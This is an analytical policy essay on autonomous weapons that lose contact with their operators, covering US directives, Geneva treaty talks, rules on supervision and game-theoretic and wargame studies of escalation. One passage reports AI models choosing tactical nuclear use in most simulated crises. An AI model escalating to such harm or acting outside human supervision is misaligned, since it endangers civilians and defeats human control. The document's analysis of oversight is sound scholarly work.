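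Under the proposal, a commander who signs a directive after receiving only part of the relevant information cannot bear full moral responsibility for the result. Similarly, doctors and courts give a patient's directive more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with medical staff. An army in a hurry could reduce the process to ticking boxes, then blame whoever signed. The proposal does not set out specific legal requirements, and a signed directive cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. If the ICRC is right that advance instructions are never a sufficient precaution, the commander must also keep trying to restore contact. The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent, because patients who sign a directive accept a risk to themselves, while the commander accepts one for the families on the road without their consent.

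## What do weapons policies and treaty talks say about lost contact?

Commanders who sign instructions for weapons that may lose contact usually work within limits set by someone higher up. Defence ministries write policies on autonomy, and diplomats have discussed a treaty for more than a decade, but few of the resulting texts directly address a broken link. The clearest rule was a single sentence in a 2012 American directive, and the Pentagon left that sentence out when it rewrote the directive in 2023.

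### The American rule of 2012

Directive 3000.09 governs how the US military develops, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

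The rule allowed a weapon that had lost its link to finish an attack on a target its operator had already chosen, so the drone diving at the truck could have carried on. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed. The rule did forbid the drone from turning to a second truck that nobody had picked. But it did not preserve the operator's ability to call off the attack, so it would not have helped the children beside the first truck.

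The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which select their own targets whether or not the link works. A ban on selecting targets without contact would have removed much of the reason for having them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that people expect such weapons to be useful where communications are poor or absent. Instead, the Pentagon required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems.

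The same senior officials could also approve a semi-autonomous weapon that broke the lost-link rule, so the rule was never an absolute ban. Weapons that complied could go through ordinary procurement without these officials' approval.

### What the 2023 version requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence on lost communications. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, annotated the new version in *NOTEWORTHY* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He promised to comment only on the most significant changes and did not mention this one.

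The omission may matter less than it seems, because another clause covers some of the same cases. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A munition that waits for approval while the link works, but finds and attacks targets by itself when the link fails, has such a mode and needs the review. But engineers have to recognise this themselves, because the new rule, unlike the old one, does not direct them to consider lost communications. They could overlook a lost-link routine that takes up one line in a settings file.

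The 2023 version also requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming cuts off contact with the operator, such a weapon can only end the engagement. According to Scharre, the requirement means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

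However, losing contact does not by itself trigger this requirement. When the enemy jammed the munition over the supply road, it had half an hour of permitted time left and was still above its six kilometres of road, so it could have kept searching without breaching either limit. Losing contact would trigger the requirement if a commander made contact with an operator one of the limits, which the directive permits but does not require.

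The Department of Defense's glossary lists jamming among the possible causes of a "failure", together with spoofing, cyber-attacks and degraded communications. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. "Minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

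The new definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, so Human Rights Watch (2023) read it too narrowly in objecting that it seems to cover only force against the wrong targets. The eleven deaths on the supply road would probably count, even though the armoured carrier was a proper target.

Another change made supervision depend more on communications. Under the 2012 policy, supervised autonomous weapons could skip senior review if they defended an installation with people in it or were on a crewed platform, so somebody was close enough to shut them down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons away from the site they defend, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, a naval air-defence system, which the Pentagon could now put on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Operators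 could then stop the weapon only over a working communications link.

The directive's own definition says a supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. Jamming is a listed cause of failure, so a weapon that operators can no longer stop when it is jammed arguably does not qualify as supervised and should go to senior review after all. It is unclear whether reviewers read the definition this strictly.

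A weapon that has already passed the review needs a new one if the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those the reviewers considered. Approval for a region with little jamming might therefore not cover a heavily jammed front like Ukraine's. Before fielding, reviewers also check that tests have covered realistic enemy action and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

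The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of four senior officials may now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text named three officials jointly. A waiver does not remove the requirement to end an engagement that exceeds its limits. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers. It is hard to judge how reviewers treat lost links in practice because, according to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

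Under the general standard in both versions, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". War on the Rocks points out that US policy does not require the military to keep a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often say it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. People can make all those decisions before launch, so a weapon that loses its link an hour later may still meet the standard.

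### A new memorandum, doctrine and bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to CSIS, it also requires a review every year after that, which gives the directive its first fixed revision cycle. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* reported that the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon could have changed its rules without publishing them. A 2023 law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but does not require it to inform the public.

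An update could settle how far a weapon may search for a target that a person chose earlier. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes before. The 2023 version treats the formation as a "specific target group", so the drones count as semi-autonomous. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the link works, an operator could look at the video and decide. If the enemy has jammed it, the answer depends on how programmers wrote the search software, and the drones may in effect become autonomous weapons.

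The military's targeting doctrine has moved towards greater autonomy. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that the Pentagon had approved a revised version in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

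Once software starts attacks and a human only monitors them, cutting the link no longer prevents new attacks, though Bloomberg's report does not mention lost links. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more detailed rules in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises them, autonomous weapons would have to:

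- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data;
- include methods for intervening or terminating;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These provisions cover most of what a supervisor needs, but three of them assume that somebody can communicate with the weapon. A fail-safe that hands control to a human does not work if the human's orders cannot reach the weapon. A jammed weapon would need a fail-safe it can carry out alone, such as landing or making its warhead safe, and the summary includes no such requirement. The records would help investigators only if they survived the strike. Another provision, for a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, could give the Pentagon its first systematic record of what weapons do after losing contact.

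In its text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so senators probably did not intend supervision to be continuous. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and give the Pentagon's testing office new work, while the administration proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The rules are not yet law. In October, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that another part of the committee's bill, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, was only in the Senate's version and might not survive. In early December, according to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were still debating what to put in the final bill.

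Other governments have published less. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* names Britain as one of the few other states with a public policy. In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain joined the United States in proposing draft treaty articles that used the Pentagon's new definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States had launched a declaration on military AI that February, which called for appropriate levels of human judgement, and for human control only over decisions about nuclear weapons. By late 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed a version issued in November 2023. The passages that *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes from the draft articles and the February declaration deal with responsible command and general precautions, and do not set a default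 behaviour for a weapon that has lost contact.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can hold up an agreement. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and adopted guiding principles in 2018. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons must consider safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. The principle does not specify what a weapon should do if the safeguards fail.

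The group met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish three years of work on a fuller text. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that resistance from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt. The group agreed on a text after the American and Russian delegations had pressed for changes for about 15 hours. Adevărul, relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes a closed session with the UN's cameras switched off and civil society groups asked to leave. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, and amendments came so fast that smaller delegations could not respond in time.

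According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, which draws on Human Rights Watch's account, the final text still recognises that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with international humanitarian law, and it restricts weapons that cannot be used in compliance with that law. Neither Politis nor Adevărul reports any provision on communications, jamming or lost links.

Several of the deleted passages could have applied to weapons that lose contact, even without mentioning it.

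| What negotiators removed | Why it matters when a link fails |
|---|---|
| A person must check targets that AI has identified before a strike | Without a link nobody can check a newly found target, so the weapon could not attack it |
| Weapons must work predictably and reliably | Users would have had to know what the weapon does after losing contact |
| Systems should be explainable and traceable | Investigators would have had a better chance of learning why a cut-off weapon attacked |
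| References to design and development | Designers determine most lost-link behaviour long before a commander uses the weapon |
| References to international law beyond IHL | Human rights law can protect civilians where interference with a weapon is not an "attack" under IHL |

The requirement to check targets was the most important loss. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also puts it first. Depending on its exact wording, the requirement might have kept a human in the loop for every target that software found, which would have given a jammed weapon a clear default. It would also have ruled out most of the weapons that armies want for jammed battlefields, which is probably why it was dropped.

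Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. The deletions make such decisions easier to defend diplomatically, but they do not authorise them. The text is not binding, it keeps the reference to human control, and an attacker's existing duties under IHL still apply. The deletions removed a chance to spell out what those duties mean for a weapon that nobody can contact.

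In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the treaty's members, extended the talks by two years but left open whether the resulting instrument will be legally binding.

### Judgement or control?

Much of the disagreement between governments concerns the words "judgement" and "control", and the difference matters when a weapon loses contact with its operator. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, and jamming cannot undo it. Human Rights Watch uses "control" to include both mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm, which a person cannot perform once their orders no longer reach the weapon.

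The United States prefers the term "judgement" and has repeatedly objected to "control" in the talks. In 2023 the Pentagon removed several references to control from its directive. An official told civil society groups that it removed the references for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgement. One of the deleted phrases was about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", and the directive now refers to such parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is arguably broader, since a jammer interferes with a weapon without taking it over. The United States has long opposed negotiating new law on autonomous weapons, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

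Russia also rejects the idea of meaningful human control, as does Israel, according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Britain, France, China and South Korea have spoken in favour of it at some point, although Britain and South Korea also backed the American-style draft articles. In 2023, Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and Turkey abstained. Turkey has a direct interest in the outcome because a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, a munition that a UN panel described as attacking in Libya without a data connection to its operator. The company disputes that description.

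Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, wants a treaty banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and require states to keep meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. The campaign does not accept "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a substitute for meaningful human control.

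Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed a treaty with a similar structure. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for instance by keeping them away from civilians. It would also require effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. This proposal deals best with lost contact, because the limits set in advance still apply when supervision fails. A weapon whose reaction to jamming nobody can predict might fall under the ban.

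Politis reports that Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that support negotiating binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, so these countries cannot start negotiations there if the United States or Russia refuses. They could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could contain stricter rules, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, probably including some of those with the most drones and jammers.

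### Three kinds of rule and a jammed link

Most proposals rely on a duty to supervise constantly, a duty to be able to intervene "where feasible", or limits set before launch. One way to compare them is to apply each to the supply road, where the enemy jammed the link at 14:10 and the families arrived at 14:15. The last row of the table gives a narrower limit that could be added to any of these rules.

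| Rule | Effect on a weapon that has lost contact | Result on the supply road |
|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision | It must stop attacking | The munition breaks off soon after 14:10 |
| Ability to intervene where feasible | It may continue if nobody can reach it | The munition attacks at 14:20 |
| Limits on time, area and target type | It may continue within those limits | The munition attacks at 14:20 |
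| At most five minutes without contact | It may continue until the five minutes end | The munition leaves the road at 14:15 |

A rule requiring constant supervision would protect the families best, but nobody could follow it literally because radio links often drop out briefly. The rule therefore needs a limit, in seconds, on how long contact can be lost, or each army would choose its own.

The rule would also outlaw any weapon designed to attack without a link, including the Harpy and, if it works as Ukrainian officials describe, the V2U. Governments that face heavy jamming will probably refuse to sign, and those that do sign may be tempted to change the settings in wartime.

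Even when a weapon stays in contact as the rules require, its operator may be unable to supervise it properly if the video is old, the drone's reported position is false or the operator has 200 weapons to watch. A useful rule would have to define supervision by what the operator can see and stop, not merely by whether the radio is connected.

**A duty to be able to intervene where feasible** is easier for governments to accept, but its strength depends on when lawyers judge feasibility. The duty required nothing of the crew at 14:20, when nobody could intervene, but at 13:55 they might still have chosen a fibre-optic drone or a munition with a narrow channel for stop orders.

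The draft articles that the six states proposed in 2023 define feasible precautions as those practically possible in "all circumstances ruling at the time". If "the time" means only the moment of the strike, jamming excuses almost any failure to take precautions. If it also includes planning, a commander who knew about the jammers had to consider alternatives. Negotiators could remove the doubt by stating that the duty to take precautions begins with design and planning.

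Even then, a state could have weaker obligations because it bought worse equipment. A manufacturer that leaves out the radio makes intervention impossible from the start, and could argue that nothing more was feasible. Negotiators cut references to design and development from the Geneva text. Those references might have helped to answer this argument.

**Limits set before launch** still apply after a weapon loses contact, except for map boundaries, which an attacker can shift by spoofing. States with very different views already accept such limits, and both the Pentagon's directive and the ICRC's proposals include them, so they are the most likely part of any agreement. On the supply road, though, the limits did not save the families, because the crew had chosen those limits assuming that an operator would be watching.

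A weapon could instead have wide limits for supervised flight and much narrower ones for when contact fails. The crew might let it search for 40 minutes with an operator in contact and five minutes without one. The shorter limit would depend on how likely civilians are to be nearby.

The Pentagon's 2012 sentence was a simple version of this idea. It let a weapon that had lost contact finish an approved attack but not choose a new target. Its main weakness was that it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. Negotiators could extend the principle to autonomous weapons by requiring states to decide, before fielding one, how long and under what conditions it may keep selecting targets without contact. Legal reviewers could test that time limit under jamming, and commanders could shorten it. Because armies could keep weapons that work without a link, Washington and Moscow would be more likely to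 accept this rule than a requirement for constant supervision. Campaigners would probably consider it too weak, because a government could choose five hours instead of five minutes.

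## Could cutting supervision escalate a war?

A rule on how long a weapon may attack without contact also affects the enemy's incentive to jam its link. If drones land as soon as they lose contact, the enemy can defeat a whole swarm with one jammer. If they keep attacking, jamming gains the enemy much less and may even make the attack worse, so the enemy has a reason to leave the link alone. But if contact is lost anyway, the drones may hit a neutral country or break a truce, and their owner can't stop them.

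### Stop or continue?

Some invented numbers show how the dilemma works. A swarm of attack drones is on its way, and the enemy expects to lose 10 units of military value if it leaves the link alone. If it cuts the link and the drones stop, it loses only 2, to the few drones that have already reached their targets. If it cuts the link and the drones continue, it loses 12, because nobody can call off strikes that an operator would have cancelled. Let p be the enemy's estimate of the chance that the drones stop:

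expected loss after cutting the link = 2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p

An enemy expects to lose less by cutting the link when 12 − 10p < 10, that is, when the probability p that the drones stop is above 0.2. If it thinks the drones are equally likely to stop or continue, it expects to lose 7 by cutting the link instead of 10 by leaving it alone, so it will cut the link. To deter the enemy, the owner has to convince it that the drones are at least 80 per cent likely to continue.

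The deterrence comes entirely from the difference between 10 and 12. If the drones only finish strikes that their operators have approved, they do about as much damage without the link as with it, so the enemy loses 10 at worst and jamming can't leave it worse off. The threat works only if unsupervised drones do the enemy more harm than supervised ones. To deter an enemy who puts p at 0.5, that harm would have to be at least 18. Much of the extra harm would probably fall on civilians.

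Once the link is lost, the government that owns the drones might well prefer them to land too, so the enemy has reason to doubt a threat that they will continue. Programming the drones to continue before they launch makes the threat more credible because nobody can change the setting afterwards, but that also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake.

### Secrecy and bluffing

An owner whose drones stop when they lose supervision has good reason to claim that they continue. The enemy knows this, so an announcement alone should hardly change what it expects the drones to do. It can learn more by examining a captured drone, or by jamming a drone and watching what it does.

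Suppose the enemy starts with p at 0.15, which is low enough to deter it. It jams a single drone over open ground, and the drone lands. A drone set to continue would land only if it malfunctioned, which happens, say, one time in ten. By Bayes' rule:

new p = 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.64

A single easy test has exposed the bluff, but bluffs about sea mines last longer because checking for mines is slow and dangerous. *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026), a report on the Strait of Hormuz during that year's war between Iran and the United States, carried the headline quotation "You just have to make people believe that you've laid mines".

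Secrecy causes the opposite problem for an owner whose drones continue without the link. If the enemy doesn't know this and puts p at 0.5, it cuts the link and loses 12 instead of 10, while the owner loses control of the strikes. Both sides may end up worse off than if the owner had published the setting. Armies still have a good reason to keep such settings secret, because an enemy who knows that a drone lands after five minutes without contact knows how long to jam it.

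American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, responded by publicly promoting a doctrine called decentralised mosaic defence. According to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026), the Revolutionary Guard had divided itself into 31 commands that can launch missiles and drones without waiting for approval from Tehran. Hilotin, in *Iran's war doctrine revealed*, interprets Araghchi's message as a deterrent as much as a statement of doctrine, warning that killing leaders would not end the fighting. In the model's terms, Araghchi was telling Iran's enemies that p was low, although these commands consist of people, who can use judgement in ways that a munition cannot.

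The model leaves out the drawbacks of jamming, which reveals the jammer's position and disrupts the enemy's own radios. If these drawbacks amount to a loss of 1 unit, the enemy gains from cutting the link only when p is above 0.3. The model also counts the enemy's losses but not the harm from a strike on a third country. Finally, it assumes that the enemy wants to limit the damage, but some enemies might welcome a massacre they could blame on the weapon's owner.

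The most serious omission is that links also fail by accident. When one does, a setting the owner chose to frighten the enemy takes effect even though the enemy has done nothing.

### Strikes that nobody ordered

Iran's doctrine caused problems for Iran almost immediately. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. The Jerusalem Post reports that one drone struck housing for foreign workers and injured one person, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice". In the same interview, which Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes, he described the military units as isolated and acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

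A government that had ordered the strike might have said the same thing. Oman had no easy way to tell whether the strike was a deliberate attack, a local commander's decision or a mistake, and each would call for a different response. If a drone was jammed before a strike, the jamming is another possible cause. The drone's owner can blame the jamming, and the side that jammed it can blame the drone's settings.

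Scharre lists unintended escalation in a crisis as one possible result of an autonomous weapon failing. He measures a system's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do before a human can correct it. That harm depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how long the correction takes. Cutting the link between the weapon and its human supervisors lengthens that delay. A wrong strike could start a war if it comes in a crisis before anyone has fired, though it may change little in a war already under way.

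Governments also disagree about what an attack on an uncrewed machine means. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, cites China's seizure of a US underwater drone in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA argues that countries may take more provocative steps when no crew is at risk, and that the thresholds for retaliation are still unclear. A government might therefore jam a drone's link thinking this is a minor act, and find that the drone's owner takes it much more seriously.

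### Striking before the link fails

Fear of losing contact can cause escalation even if nobody cuts the link. Suppose that a strike now is worth 6 to a commander, because the picture is unclear, but would be worth 10 in an hour, when scouts have reported. If the enemy cuts the link during that hour, the drones land and are worth nothing. With q as the chance of that happening:

value of waiting = 10 × (1 − q)

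Waiting is better only if q is below 0.4. If the enemy moves enough jammers forward to raise q above that, the commander has a reason to strike at once, with worse information, even if the enemy moved them purely for defence.

Drones set to continue without a link remove much of this pressure, because the commander no longer loses them by waiting, but they also make unwanted strikes more likely. Commanders can also relieve the pressure by giving subordinates permission in advance to act if contact fails. Iran's provincial commanders had such permission, and the United States made similar arrangements for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Bracken (2020) writes in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* that American planners realised in the 1980s that communications were the weak point in their nuclear forces. They spent heavily on protecting them and clarified who could order retaliation,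 including by delegating launch authority beforehand.

Soviet leaders also feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. By 1985 the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Nicholas Thompson described it in a 2009 Wired article that Avin and Amadae cite. Officials had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors registered explosions and the links were dead, launch authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

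Perimeter left the final step to people, and a lost communications link alone could not trigger it. Thompson's sources said it reduced the pressure to launch early, because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch the system on and wait. But an attack on Soviet communications would have met one of the conditions for triggering it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack on those communications.

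Status-6, a newer Russian weapon, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that needs autonomy because radio signals travel too badly under water for its designers to rely on a link. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes how it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and evade defences by itself, presumably after an American strike had destroyed the Kremlin. The poor radio link would also make it hard to call back.

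### Attacks that look nuclear

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of a nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. Many of them also serve non-nuclear forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. Suppose one side blinds a satellite to stop the other from using it to intercept non-nuclear missiles. If the same satellite also provides warning of a nuclear attack, its owner may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. James Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* argues that the vulnerability of such systems raises the risk of a nuclear war that neither side intended.

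Avin and Amadae, drawing on Acton, add that the attacker may not know that a system has a nuclear role. Its owner may also have protected it less carefully because nobody thinks of it as nuclear. A planner who wants to stop a drone swarm might disable a relay satellite without knowing that it also carries nuclear orders.

Avin and Amadae say nuclear deterrence depends on an "always/never" standard, under which authorised people can always detect an attack and launch a response, and unauthorised people can never launch. Hidden cyber intrusions undermine confidence that either condition holds. A government that doesn't know its systems are damaged may make reckless threats, while one that overestimates the damage may strike first. Avin and Amadae also criticise the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review for presenting nuclear retaliation as a deterrent to cyberattack. A defender may struggle to detect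 such an attack or identify who carried it out, so the policy adds another way for a false alarm to lead to catastrophe.

They concede that it is hard to describe every step from a hacked peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. A misread attack could lead to escalation in fewer steps, because the people in charge still control their weapons and only have to draw the wrong conclusion.

Bracken shows how little it takes to confuse command systems. Although the attackers of 11 September 2001 did not target American communications, the air defence command had to ask three times for a civil aviation official to join an emergency call. The official who joined, fourteen minutes after the first request, knew nothing about the emergency procedures. The president's aircraft headed for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where crews were loading live nuclear weapons onto bombers for an unrelated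 exercise. Russia's president wanted to know why American forces were going on higher alert, but the White House could not put the call through.

No escalation followed, and Russia was not at war with the United States. The episode is good evidence that communications can fail in ways no planner expects, but weaker evidence that these failures lead to war. Such a failure would be more dangerous if the two countries were already fighting and one had just attacked the other's satellites.

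Bracken wants military planners to separate attacks meant to destroy communications from those that damage them as a side effect, and to assess the second kind of damage as they already assess harm to civilians, but he does not propose a ban on attacking communications. Without these steps, political leaders may approve attacks as "conventional" without realising that the targets also serve nuclear forces. The steps would improve the attacker's decisions. They would do less to prevent the country under attack from misreading the attack, because it can see that a satellite has stopped working but not what the attacker intended.

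### Weapons that miss the ceasefire

On 7 April 2026 President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire with Iran. About two hours later, Iranian state television read out an order from the new supreme leader for all units to stop firing, according to Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). The White House warned that the order might take time to reach the lower ranks of the Revolutionary Guard. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that many units were already operating without central direction, and that air strikes and an internet blackout had crippled what remained of the command system.

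Attacks continued for hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran claims it is weighing strikes on IDF West Bank, Lebanon positions* reports missiles fired at Israel and an Iranian attack that started a fire in Bahrain. Orders to stop may have arrived slowly, but some of the launches may have been deliberate, since Iranian media complained that Israel was still attacking and spoke of retaliation. The United States could not easily tell delayed orders from deliberate attacks, partly because its own air strikes had damaged the network that would have carried the order to stop.

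A human unit can at least hear about a truce on the radio, but a munition without a link can't receive an order to stop. A munition with the Harpy's endurance of 2.5 hours, launched just before Trump's announcement, could have kept searching for targets for half an hour after the Iranian order. Most flying weapons run out of fuel within hours, so the danger from them is brief, though one strike may be enough to end a new truce.

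Mines last much longer. According to *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026), American officials told The New York Times that Iran might not have accurate records of all the mines it had laid in the strait. Iran's deputy foreign minister denied that the country was laying mines (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Experts told Finley and colleagues that clearing the strait could take months.

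An Iranian news agency cited by Rudaw reported that a tanker hit a mine and exploded on 26 July after leaving the route Iran prescribed. That account suits Iran's claim to control the strait. Fighting had resumed by then, so the mine may have been newly laid. Even so, the case shows why any weapon that can lie in wait needs an expiry time, whether it is a mine or an underwater drone left on the seabed for months.

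### What wargames add

Nobody has observed a war between major powers with large autonomous forces, so researchers use war games. The best known took place at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which published the results in 2020. Yuna Wong, the lead author of those results, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the players faced a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and everyone had autonomous systems.

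An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans.

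After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, causing more casualties. The game ended there, but the American team said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

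RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. Players had also used autonomy settings to signal resolve. An attack on the link between a weapon and its supervisors would interfere with that signalling, because the other side could no longer tell whether the weapon was autonomous because its operators had chosen that setting or because it had lost contact.

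The game provides limited evidence about whether cutting supervision escalates a war. The one attack that cut a link achieved almost nothing, and the first deaths followed a decision to sink a crewed submarine. But the game does suggest that cutting a link could make escalation more likely if weapons keep attacking after losing contact, because machines would then make the decisions. RAND judged escalation least likely where people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire.

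Newer games give mixed results. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team playing the US National Security Council told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. The threat was risky, but China later backed down and did not invade Taiwan. In the game with a more cautious AI team, China invaded.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a game in which players took the roles of senior Chinese military leaders. They chose to require human approval before an untried defensive system, which had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, could fire. The paper reports that this was not cautious enough, and a crisis followed within days. Keeping a human in the loop may therefore fail to prevent escalation even when the link between the human and the weapon works.

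CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a more experimental design, a series of crisis games in which players had different amounts of information about the other side's AI. It questions the common assumption that AI makes crises less stable. The Atlantic Council's Aquatic Tiger, a two-day game about Taiwan in 2026, included underwater drones that could communicate only occasionally. It was designed to explore what such drones could do for the US military, not to test escalation.

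The most alarming figures come from King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which set AI models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. A reply in War on the Rocks in September 2026 suggested that the objectives the models were given might explain this better than the models' own tendencies do, but it had too few runs to settle the question. Both studies tested AI in the role of a national leader, not in control of a munition that has lost its operator.

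Games can still change policy. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) reports that Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war and helped turn officials against the idea that they could control nuclear escalation. A single game is better at revealing a possible outcome than at measuring how likely it is. A useful experiment would repeat the same crisis many times, cut the link at the same point, and tell half the teams that their weapons would stop and the other half that they would continue. None of the published accounts of these games describes such a comparison.

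### Can disruption end a war sooner?

There are also good arguments that cutting supervision may not escalate a war. If weapons stop when they lose contact, an attacker can jam them instead of launching a bombing raid. Disrupting command can also weaken an attack that is already under way. According to Bracken, American planners expected a Soviet strike on their communications to make the American reply "ragged" and less devastating than a coordinated one.

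Whole armies may stop fighting too. Karaburan (2026) says in *Iran announces decentralized mosaic defense system* that Iraqi divisions gave up or dispersed in 2003 once they lost contact with Baghdad. The article offers little evidence, and heavy bombing and poor morale must have contributed. Karaburan also says that Iran learned from Iraq's collapse and reorganised the Revolutionary Guard in 2005 so that its provincial commands could fight without orders. If so, cutting contact may work best the first time, because other governments then build forces that keep fighting without it.

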